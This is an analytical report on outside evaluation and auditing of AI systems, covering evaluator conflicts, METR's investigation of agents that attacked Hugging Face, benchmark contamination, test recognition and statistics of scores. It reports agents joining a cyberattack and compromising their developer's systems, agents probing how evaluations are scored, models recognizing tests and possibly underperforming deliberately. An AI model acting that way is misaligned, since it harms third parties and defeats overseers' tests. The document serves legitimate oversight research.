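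Other evaluators also work in a hurry. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Rushed tests tend to make a model look less capable than it is, because evaluators have less time to draw out its abilities. A company that allows only a few days therefore tends to get a more reassuring result, though its reason may be that it is racing a competitor to launch.

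Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, blames the companies' bargaining power, because an evaluator who refuses a company's terms may lose access to the model. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A clearinghouse might also help if it refused to assign auditors to any company that gave them too little time.

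An auditor can have a conflict of interest because of other business it does with the company it audits. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, so an Accenture evaluator who reported a serious fault in Anthropic's models would be criticizing a product that colleagues were helping to sell. NPR found that the two companies did not address this potential conflict in their press releases. There is no evidence that it has affected an assessment.

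Nonprofit auditors also have conflicts of interest. METR, a research group that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, does not accept payment from AI companies for its assessments. But it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It works from a research center that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR says it now has a policy for weighing such conflicts against the skills a project needs.

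These ties would be hard to avoid completely. The field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. Excluding everyone with a friend at an AI company might rule out most of the people able to do the work. Academics and government agencies could widen the pool, but many would need time to learn how the companies' systems work.

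Evaluators also disagree about how much even a well-run test can establish. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies loss of control, said results are very hard to generalize beyond the settings in which researchers tested the model. But he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not cheating on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. An auditor who checks a company's controls avoids part of this difficulty, because checking whether an alarm works is easier than predicting everything that might set it off.

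### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The most detailed public record of an outside investigation's terms comes from METR's work at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, and had also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems.

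OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. On July 29 the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched questions METR had already proposed for this kind of investigation, such as what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the hacking benchmark had contributed to the misbehavior.

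OpenAI also set the period that the investigation covered. It told METR that it chose June 26 as the start because a model first gained administrator access to a shared system that day, and July 13 as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. Both reasons are sensible, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that the period left out earlier incidents during training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's plans to fix the problems.

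The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they found gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had around 1,300, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR estimated that the transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on their main message board in the week of the incident.

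That is far more evidence than an outsider could have gathered, but METR still did not get everything it thinks a thorough investigation needs. It had described those needs in an earlier proposal, which The Decoder covered in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

| What METR thinks investigators need | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | It could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that made up about 95 percent of the agents |
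| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small part of the activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because the agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training |

OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the research model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This is a good safety reason for refusing access, but it meant nobody outside the company could try to reproduce what had happened.

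METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It needed the models to read transcripts that often ran to millions of words or word fragments. This made the investigators unusually dependent on OpenAI. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found mistakes in the model's analysis and could not rule out that the model had presented some evidence misleadingly. METR also said it could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

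OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited the report to 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changes to its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

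Two safeguards reduced the risk that these edits would mislead readers. The report marks many of the places where OpenAI removed something, and a statement on the first page says that, apart from the omissions it notes, OpenAI cut nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also disclosed that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

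The report revealed that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The Wall Street Journal credits it with laying the groundwork for a national panic over AI safety. This is good evidence that a company can invite an evaluator, keep the right to redact and still get a damaging report. But Hugging Face was publishing its own account of the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident quiet. A company might use its right to redact more aggressively on a problem that nobody else knew about.

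Some readers thought the terms were too restrictive. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a copy of the report on the discussion site LessWrong, blamed OpenAI rather than METR. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator with control over its own report and the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. If companies would not agree to this, the commenter said, legislators should consider requiring it for serious incidents.

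METR answered factual questions about the agents but did not judge OpenAI's controls against a standard, so its work was an evaluation rather than an audit. In October OpenAI disclosed a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. This pilot was closer to the Accord's third layer. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the pilot's findings too.

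### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Outside investigators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On September 1, The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's reasoning. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected the three of giving an outside researcher details of its model designs. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in chats with that person on Signal, an encrypted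 messaging app. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source of the leak.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They added that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns and that many of its staff work productively with outside safety groups. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

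The researchers reject this account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said he had OpenAI's permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets before sharing it.

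Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so its objection is unclear. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to The Information. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

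The public evidence isn't enough to decide between these accounts. OpenAI has not identified the information it says the researchers mishandled, perhaps because doing so would reveal it. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. A company is entitled to protect its model designs, and disappearing messages make it harder to establish what someone shared. But Korbak says such messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and their use does not show that anyone leaked a secret.

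The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from its work with METR. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports, however, that OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' parting letter and remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators. Its later announcement of the pilot with METR and Redwood partly supports this, although the Journal's description does not make clear whether that work took place before or after the dismissals.

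The effect on other employees may matter more for future audits. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable if employees do not know which conversations could get them fired. An auditor might then receive every document it asked for but not hear from engineers who know what else it should request.

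Clear rules about what companies share with auditors would help both sides. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff access to its offices, internal tools and systems. It told its employees to share information with them, except in a few categories, such as model architectures, which it said had a high risk of leaking. Employees can follow a rule like that, and readers of METR's future reports can infer from it that METR may know little about how Anthropic designs its models.

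### How payment, access and editing can change a report

The company in the earlier example claims that its monitoring catches at least 95 of every 100 attempts to use its model for hacking. An auditor plants 100 attempts in the public product and 100 among the AI agents that the company's own staff use. The monitoring catches 98 in the public product and 80 inside the company. The total is 178 out of 200, or 89 percent, so the claim is false.

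Suppose the company had given the auditor access only to the public product. The auditor would have planted 100 attempts there, seen the monitoring catch 98, and reported that the claim held. The report would be accurate for the public product, but a reader could easily think it covered the whole company. Desai warns that customers make the same mistake when they read a favorable report with a narrow scope as an endorsement of the entire system.

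Now suppose the auditor has full access but hopes to renew a $3 million contract. Of the 22 attempts that the monitoring missed, 14 set off a low-priority alert that nobody read for a week. A strict auditor would count these as misses, because a hacker could do a great deal of damage in a week. A more generous one could argue that the monitoring did detect them, which would raise the total detected to 192 out of 200, or 96 percent, and the claim would hold. An auditor who wanted the renewal could reach that result without lying, by settling one debatable question in the client's favor.

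Finally, suppose the auditor has full access and counts strictly, but the company can edit the report. The company removes the results for its internal agents as confidential. It also removes the overall total, because readers could use it to work out those results. The published report then contains one figure, 98 out of 100.

| Conditions | Published result | Does the claim seem to hold? |
|---|---|---|
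| Full access, strict counting, no edits | 178 of 200 (89 percent) | No |
| Access to the public product only | 98 of 100 (98 percent) | Yes |
| Auditor counts the late alerts as catches | 192 of 200 (96 percent) | Yes |
| Company removes the internal results | 98 of 100 (98 percent) | Yes |

A clearinghouse would mainly help reduce generous counting, because an auditor that did not need the company's goodwill would have less reason to be generous. Review by a second auditor, or a rule written in advance about late alerts, could also help. None of these would by itself solve the problem of access. An auditor chosen by lot and paid from a common fund would still report 98 percent if it saw only the public product, so the clearinghouse would also need the power to insist on wider access.

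A contract could address editing more simply by letting the company remove evidence but never the auditor's conclusion, and by requiring the report to mark each cut. The company could then keep the figures for its internal agents secret, but readers would still learn that its claim was false. Companies also need a way to correct mistakes, and Brundage and colleagues would let them challenge factual errors without influencing the conclusions. METR's agreement with OpenAI offered weaker protection. It let OpenAI remove any non-public finding, although METR could warn readers in general terms if it thought something important was missing.

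Taking the choice of auditor away from the company is most useful when the auditor has to make judgment calls, which will happen often because the field has so few settled standards. This change would take time to set up, but the terms on access and editing could improve sooner. For the Accord's signatories, those terms will depend largely on their contracts with auditors, and the Accord does not require them to publish these contracts.

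## Does publishing the metrics weaken the tests?

A test can lose its value if people know too much about it. People who oppose publication for this reason often conflate three worries. Developers might train their models on a test they have seen. A model might recognize a test and behave differently, or find a way to score well without doing the task. And attackers might learn from the test material. How serious each worry is depends on what the government publishes. The entries below are judgments, and the evidence for them is uneven.

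| What the government publishes | Could developers train to it? | Could models recognize or exploit it? | Could attackers use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject, such as hacking | Only by changing the model's hacking ability in general | Hardly | Hardly |
| The metric, such as the share of tasks completed | A little | Only if the scoring rules reveal a shortcut | Hardly |
| The threshold, such as 50 percent | Yes, by aiming just below it | Hardly | A little, because it shows what officials fear |
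| The tasks | Yes | Yes, once later models train on them | Yes, if they contain unfixed software flaws |
| Transcripts of models' attempts | Yes, because they contain solutions | Yes, for the same reason as the tasks | Yes, more than anything else on this list |

### Training to a known test

The best recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of each problem and the code from before programmers fixed it, and hidden tests check the model's repair. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, and developers began routinely quoting scores on it when they launched new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the answers,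 and many of the hidden tests were faulty.

To check whether models had been exposed to the answers, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task: OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the task's description, the original fix and the hidden tests. It had 15 turns to get details from the other model and could change its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

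All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited parts of the description and the fix when given only a task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

OpenAI does not estimate how much this exposure raised scores, but it found signs that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including one that required a parameter the task description didn't mention. In its reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

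Keeping the benchmark secret would not have solved the problem, because the tasks came from public code. The model could have learned the same information from the software's public release notes. A government that builds classified tests from well-known software flaws or textbook biology could have the same problem.

OpenAI found the faulty tests by auditing 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent, or about 82 tasks. Most of the faulty tests rejected correct solutions because they required one way of writing the code or checked for features that the description left out. The 82 tasks make up about 16 percent of the benchmark. The best score had already reached 80.9 percent, and a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84 percent.

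OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and found fewer and milder signs of exposure in it. But within eight months the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, identified 200 broken tasks, and that engineers identified 249 in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

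The steep rise in scores doesn't prove that developers trained to the test, since models were also getting better at programming. The audits do show a drawback of secrecy. OpenAI could find the faults because it could read the tasks. If an agency lets no outsider read its tasks, its mistakes may go uncorrected for years.

Developers also have different incentives on these benchmarks than in government reviews. A developer wants a high score in programming, but it may want a low score in hacking, because a high one could delay its launch. Accidental exposure to the hacking tasks would raise the model's score and make it look more dangerous than it is. A developer that set out to cheat would instead train the model to fail the government's 50 hacking tasks while leaving it able to do similar ones.

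A developer would need to know the tasks to weaken its model only on those tasks. If it knew only the subject, it would have to weaken the model's hacking ability in general, which would make the model safer. Publishing the threshold carries an intermediate risk. A developer whose model scored 55 percent in its own tests might weaken it until it scored 49 percent, just under the threshold, and then stop. With only 50 tasks, though, chance alone could put the model back over the threshold.

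### Models that recognize a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. Their results imply that the best model, given one of each, would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Newer models may well do better. In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior", although it could not see those tests.

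A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested most weakens tests of behavior, such as whether it deceives its user, because it might behave well only when it suspects a test. Recognition weakens a test of hacking ability only if the model deliberately underperforms.

Publishing tasks and transcripts makes it easier for later models to recognize a test, since they may train on this material and learn, for example, that test networks are unusually tidy or that certain company names are always invented. Publishing the subject or the threshold adds little to this risk. But secrecy gives only partial protection, because a model has to read the task to attempt it, and an artificial detail can reveal that it is a test.

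A separate problem is that models can exploit weak tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, some hidden tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. Engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks. Publishing detailed scoring rules would help a model find such gaps, but it would also help outside experts find and close them. Withholding the rules doesn't remove a model's incentive to look for them. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how their evaluation was scored.

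### What attackers could learn

A transcript of a successful attack is the most useful thing an attacker could get because it lists the steps in order and shows which approaches failed. In hacking, this danger usually fades as software makers fix their products and customers install the updates, but a method for making a nerve agent stays dangerous. An agency could therefore publish its hacking tasks after a year or two but withhold its chemistry tasks indefinitely. Publishing tasks of any age still lets developers train to the test, so the agency can't rely on those tasks again.

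### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The closest comparison is the Federal Reserve's annual stress test of large American banks. The Fed invents a severe recession and uses 21 linked models to project each bank's income and losses over nine quarters. In 2026 the hypothetical recession included 10 percent unemployment and a 30 percent fall in house prices.

Since 2020 the results have helped determine how much capital a bank must hold to absorb losses. The Fed measures capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. It takes the bank's starting ratio, subtracts the lowest ratio in the projection, and adds a year of planned dividends. A bank that starts at 12 percent, falls to 9 percent and plans dividends worth 0.5 percent would need a buffer of 3.5 percent. If it rearranged its investments so that the models projected a fall to only 9.4 percent, its buffer would shrink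 to 3.1 percent. With $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, it would need $2 billion less capital, even if it were no safer.

The Fed has long published the scenario in February and each bank's projected losses, revenues and capital ratios in June. In 2019 it began to describe the structure of its models in more detail and list their main variables, but still withheld much of what a bank would need to reproduce the results.

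In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Governor Michael Barr (2025) compares full disclosure to handing out the test questions in advance. He expects banks to move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and to complain about a model only when it raises their capital requirements. He also fears that a long comment process would make the models slow to adapt. He notes that before the 2008 crisis, supervisors' stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac became formulaic and missed the growing danger.

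Banks' trade associations sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that it should publish the models and scenarios for comment. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, also criticized the old system for "the absence of any meaningful appeals process", according to American Banker.

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed a much more open system, in which the Fed would publish its models every year, including their equations, variables and coefficients, and explain their limitations. It would also invite comments on the scenarios and on any model change that could move one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by at least 0.1. The Fed released the full documentation with the proposal, so banks could study the models before it decided whether to adopt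 the new system.

The proposal also included protections against gaming. The Fed would test each bank's balance sheet as it stood on September 30, instead of December 31, and publish the proposed scenarios by October 15, so a bank could not adjust the tested balance sheet after seeing them. The drawback is that the data would be three months older. For banks with large trading operations, the Fed would also choose the date for testing trading positions from a full year, instead of five months. This would make it harder for a bank to look safe only around the time of the test.

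### The evidence on gaming

Barr's best example comes from the late 2010s, when some banks bought short-term protection against a deep recession much like the one in the test. The protection was cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and it cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But banks could not have afforded to keep renewing it as a real recession approached. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

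This shows that banks will game a stress test if they can. It is weaker evidence for withholding the models, because the banks gamed the test without the full models. They needed only a good idea of what the hypothetical recession would look like.

Nobody has measured how much more gaming full disclosure would cause. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, says the Fed expected more gaming but did not estimate its effect on capital. He adds that revised models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 stress test. But that increase comes from less cautious modeling, and the Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of it.

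The House Financial Services Committee countered in a statement that if banks can do better on a disclosed test without reducing their risks, the Fed's models must have material weaknesses. That is true, but all models simplify, so the Fed could never remove all of their weaknesses before publishing them. Likewise, a test made up of 50 hacking tasks can't cover every way to break into a network.

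The Fed left banks' capital buffers unchanged while it revised the system. Barr (2026) objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that this decision froze the buffers at outdated levels, and argued that it showed the comment process was already making the test stagnate. All 32 banks stayed above their minimums in the June 2026 test, but the Federal Reserve (2026) confirmed that the results would not change their requirements.

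The Board approved the final rules by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules largely follow the proposals, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Each year, the Fed will test banks with large trading operations against two hypothetical market shocks and count whichever causes the larger loss, which should make it less useful to prepare for just one. The first test to use models revised after public comment will be in 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how banks will respond.

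### Where the comparison fails

Publishing test tasks is riskier for an AI review than publishing the Fed's equations is for a bank stress test. A bank that knows the equations still has to buy or sell something to change its result, while an AI developer that has the tasks can change the model's score on them with almost no effect on its other abilities.

The Fed also has powers that a voluntary reviewer lacks. Large banks must take the test and supply detailed data, and supervisors can act if they see a bank gaming it. A developer can decline a review or keep training its model after the review ends. But a voluntary review could still adapt the Fed's practice of fixing the balance sheet before releasing the scenario. A developer could hand over a final version of the model before officials chose the tasks, and later show that it had released the same version.

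The Fed has little reason to worry about attackers, because its equations wouldn't help anyone attack a bank. Its openness is therefore a poor precedent for publishing hacking transcripts, but a better one for publishing criteria and results. Even Barr, the most prominent critic of full disclosure in banking, wants the Fed to keep publishing each bank's results, which is much more than the US government publishes about its AI reviews.

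### Disclosing more without spoiling the test

The simplest method is to publish the criteria and keep the tasks private, which critics of the August framework favor. The agency could also release a few sample tasks. OpenAI now recommends privately written benchmarks because models are less likely to have seen them. If a model does much better on public tasks than on equally hard private ones, it may have trained on the public ones.

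Private tasks can be as faulty as public ones. Auditors with security clearances could read them and publish the share they found broken, much as OpenAI's engineers did. The agency could also let outsiders inspect a small random sample. If 15 of its 50 tasks were broken, about the rate OpenAI estimated for SWE-Bench Pro, a random sample of five would include at least one of them about 85 percent of the time.

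Replacing the tasks regularly limits the damage from a leak, but it takes a lot of work. To create the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and many of the 500 still turned out to be faulty. New tasks may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so an agency would need to keep some tasks from one round to the next to make the scores comparable.

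An agency that replaces its tasks can publish the old ones after a delay. Outsiders would see them too late to influence a launch but could still find mistakes before the next review. OpenAI suggests protecting published tasks with passwords and canary strings, unique markers that let developers filter a file out of their training data. Both measures depend partly on developers' cooperation.

### Committing to a threshold in advance

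None of these methods stops officials from moving a secret threshold after they see a favored company's score, but a cryptographic commitment can help. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. If the function is secure, nobody can feasibly recover the file from its string or find two files that produce the same string.

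The procedure would work as follows.

1. Before it gets access to the model, the agency writes a file *m* containing the threshold, the tasks, the scoring rules and the number of attempts.
2. It generates a long random number *r* and keeps it secret.
3. It joins the two, computes the hash *h* = H(*r*, *m*), and publishes *h* with the date. With a common function such as SHA-256, *h* is 64 characters long.
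4. It tests the model and makes its decision.
5. Later, once the tasks are out of use, it publishes *m* and *r*.
6. Anyone can compute H(*r*, *m*) on an ordinary laptop and compare the result with the published *h*. If they match, the agency has not changed the file since it published the hash.

The random number stops people from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only a threshold in whole percentages, a developer could quickly hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. With a long random number in the file, the developer would have to guess that too.

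If the agency wants to reveal the threshold but keep the tasks secret, it could publish a separate hash for the threshold and for each task, each computed with its own random number. It could then reveal the threshold after the launch, show five tasks to outside experts, and keep the other 45 for later reviews.

A match proves only that the file is the one the agency committed to. It doesn't prove that the threshold was sensible, that the tasks were good, or that the agency used either when it tested the model. Officials could still misreport the score, and they could have given a favored developer the file before the test. To catch a misreported score, an auditor would have to compare the file with the records of the test.

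The agency could also cheat by publishing a separate hash for each of the 101 possible thresholds, then revealing only the one that suited its decision. A public register with one numbered entry per review would prevent this. The agency might also refuse to reveal the file. Everyone could see that it had refused, but they could not tell whether it was protecting a secret or hiding a change.

The commitment can be useful even if a classified threshold never becomes public. The agency could publish the hash before testing and show the congressional intelligence committees the file and the random number afterwards, instead of giving them a dated copy in advance.

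## What an outsider can check in a published evaluation

A published hash can show that an agency kept its threshold fixed, but not that the model's score justified the decision. To judge that, outsiders need facts about the test, and which facts they need depends on what they want to check. They might check whether a report's conclusion follows from its results, recompute the score from the data, rerun the test on the same model, or confirm that the model on sale is the one the evaluators tested.

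| Check | What it can expose | What the evaluator must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Read the conclusion | An overconfident or irrelevant claim | The claim, the metric, any threshold, the number of tasks and attempts, and the uncertainty |
| Recompute the score | Mistakes in arithmetic, missing runs and unsuitable statistics | The result of every attempt at every task, and the rule for combining them |
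| Rerun the test | Faulty tasks, weak elicitation and results that depend on one laboratory's setup | The tasks, tools, prompts, settings and scoring code, with access to the same model |
| Match the deployed model | A change to the model or its safeguards after the test | An identifier for the tested version that users can compare with the version they have |

A result can pass one check and fail another. For example, an evaluator could release accurate data about a model that its developer replaced a week later.

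### A score near the threshold

Suppose a government restricts any model that can solve at least 50 percent of a certain kind of hacking task. A reviewer gives a model 40 of these tasks. The model solves 16, or 40 percent, and the reviewer reports that it is below the threshold.

The 40 tasks are a sample of the many that the reviewer could have chosen, so luck affects the score. A model that could solve exactly half of all such tasks would still solve 16 or fewer of a random 40 about 13 percent of the time. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. It contains every true success rate *p* that satisfies

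|*s* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *s* is the observed success rate and *n* is the number of tasks. The figure 1.96 makes this a 95 percent interval: if reviewers repeated the exercise many times with new tasks, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate.

If a model solves 16 of 40 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 26 to 55 percent. The interval includes the 50 percent threshold, so a reviewer can say that the model scored below 50 percent on these tasks, but not that its ability is below 50 percent. With 40 successes in 100 tasks, the interval would run from 31 percent to just under 50. With only 40 tasks, a model would have to solve 13 or fewer for the whole interval to fall below the threshold.

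The government also needs a rule for unclear results. It could restrict a model only when the whole interval lies above 50 percent, which would clear this one and avoid delaying harmless products. To avoid releasing dangerous products, it could instead clear a model only when the whole interval lies below 50 percent, and then it would restrict this one. Both rules are defensible, so a reader who knows the score but not the rule can't tell whether the government followed its rule.

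### Attempts and elicitation

The reviewer in the example also left out how many attempts the model had at each task. Suppose another model has a 20 percent chance of solving each task in one attempt. With one attempt at each of the 40 tasks, the reviewer could expect it to solve 8. With ten independent attempts at each, its chance of solving a task at least once is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent, so the reviewer could expect it to solve about 36. The verdict changes between three attempts, when the chance of solving a task is 49 percent, and four, when it is 59 percent.

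Attempts are rarely so independent. A third model might solve the same 8 tasks on every attempt and never solve the other 32. It would also score 20 percent with one attempt, and its score would stay at 20 percent with ten. A reader needs the results for each task to distinguish this model from one whose attempts are independent.

The right number of attempts depends on the threat. The ten-attempt test is more realistic when an attacker can fail unnoticed and try again, and the one-attempt test when the first mistake would set off an alarm. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network that includes the United States and Britain, asks evaluators to document the metric and how they combine attempts. Even a stated number can be ambiguous. UK AISI captioned one chart of hacking results "average success rate", given five attempts per task. On its own, that caption could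 mean the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of tasks the model solved at least once.

Other elicitation choices can change a score just as much. Evaluators often rewrite their prompts until a model does better, and if they do this on the same tasks they report, they may find a prompt that suits only those tasks. NAAIMES therefore recommends, as a rule of thumb, setting aside a handful of tasks for exploration, using 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and keeping 20 to 30 percent for the final score. This would leave the reviewer with 40 tasks only about 10 for the final score. Four successes in 10 give an interval from 17 to 69 percent, which is almost useless for judging whether a model meets a threshold of 50 percent.

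The guide covers automatically graded tests and leaves the special problems of testing AI agents to other documents. Most serious hacking tests involve agents, so a complete record of one would also have to include details such as the agent's tools and the network it worked in.

### What the uncertainty refers to

The interval in the example treats the 40 tasks as a sample. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (published by NIST as AI 800-3) that whether this is appropriate depends on the question. They distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on one fixed set of tasks, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all the tasks that might have been in the set.

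Suppose the model in the example attempts all 40 tasks many times, always solving the same 16 and never the others. Its benchmark accuracy is 40 percent, with almost no uncertainty, but its generalized accuracy could be anywhere from 26 to 55 percent, because it might do better or worse on a different 40 tasks. The reviewer was therefore right if the government's threshold refers to those 40 tasks, but the result is inconclusive if the threshold refers to hacking ability.

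For *m* tasks with *k* attempts at each, the variance of the average score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is roughly

*B*/*m* + *W*/(*mk*),

where *B* measures how much the model's chance of success differs between tasks, and *W* measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same task. More attempts reduce only the second term. An evaluator who runs the same 40 tasks a thousand times will learn a great deal about those tasks but may learn little more about hacking in general. For benchmark accuracy, only the second term matters.

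Keller and colleagues analyzed 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Similar averages can also hide differences in consistency. A group of models scored about 83 percent both on questions about simple tables and on questions about logical fallacies, but their answers to any one table question were more consistent than their answers to any one fallacy question.

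AI 800-3 recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the AI models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. In NIST's tests, these mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but they depend on more assumptions about the data. AI 800-3 also asks evaluators to choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. An outsider without the data can still apply this advice by asking whether a report's margin of error covers new tasks or only new attempts at the same tasks.

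### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a good example because it covers both downloadable and closed models and uses both public and private tests. CAISI completed it on July 8, 2026, about three weeks after GLM-5.2's release. The 21-page report compares GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine capability benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Size | Tasks public? | GLM-5.2's score (percent) |
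|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, into attacks | 41 flaws | Yes | 21.4 ± 0.9 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 285 puzzles | Yes | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
| PortBench | Rewrite software tools in another programming language | Not given | No | 41.7 ± 4.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real software | 489 problems | Yes | 75.3 ± 2.0 |
| FrontierScience | Answer science olympiad questions | Not given | Yes | 74.5 ± 3.1 |
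| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | Not given | Yes | 91.4 ± 2.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve contest mathematics | 30 problems | Yes | 98.6 ± 0.8 |
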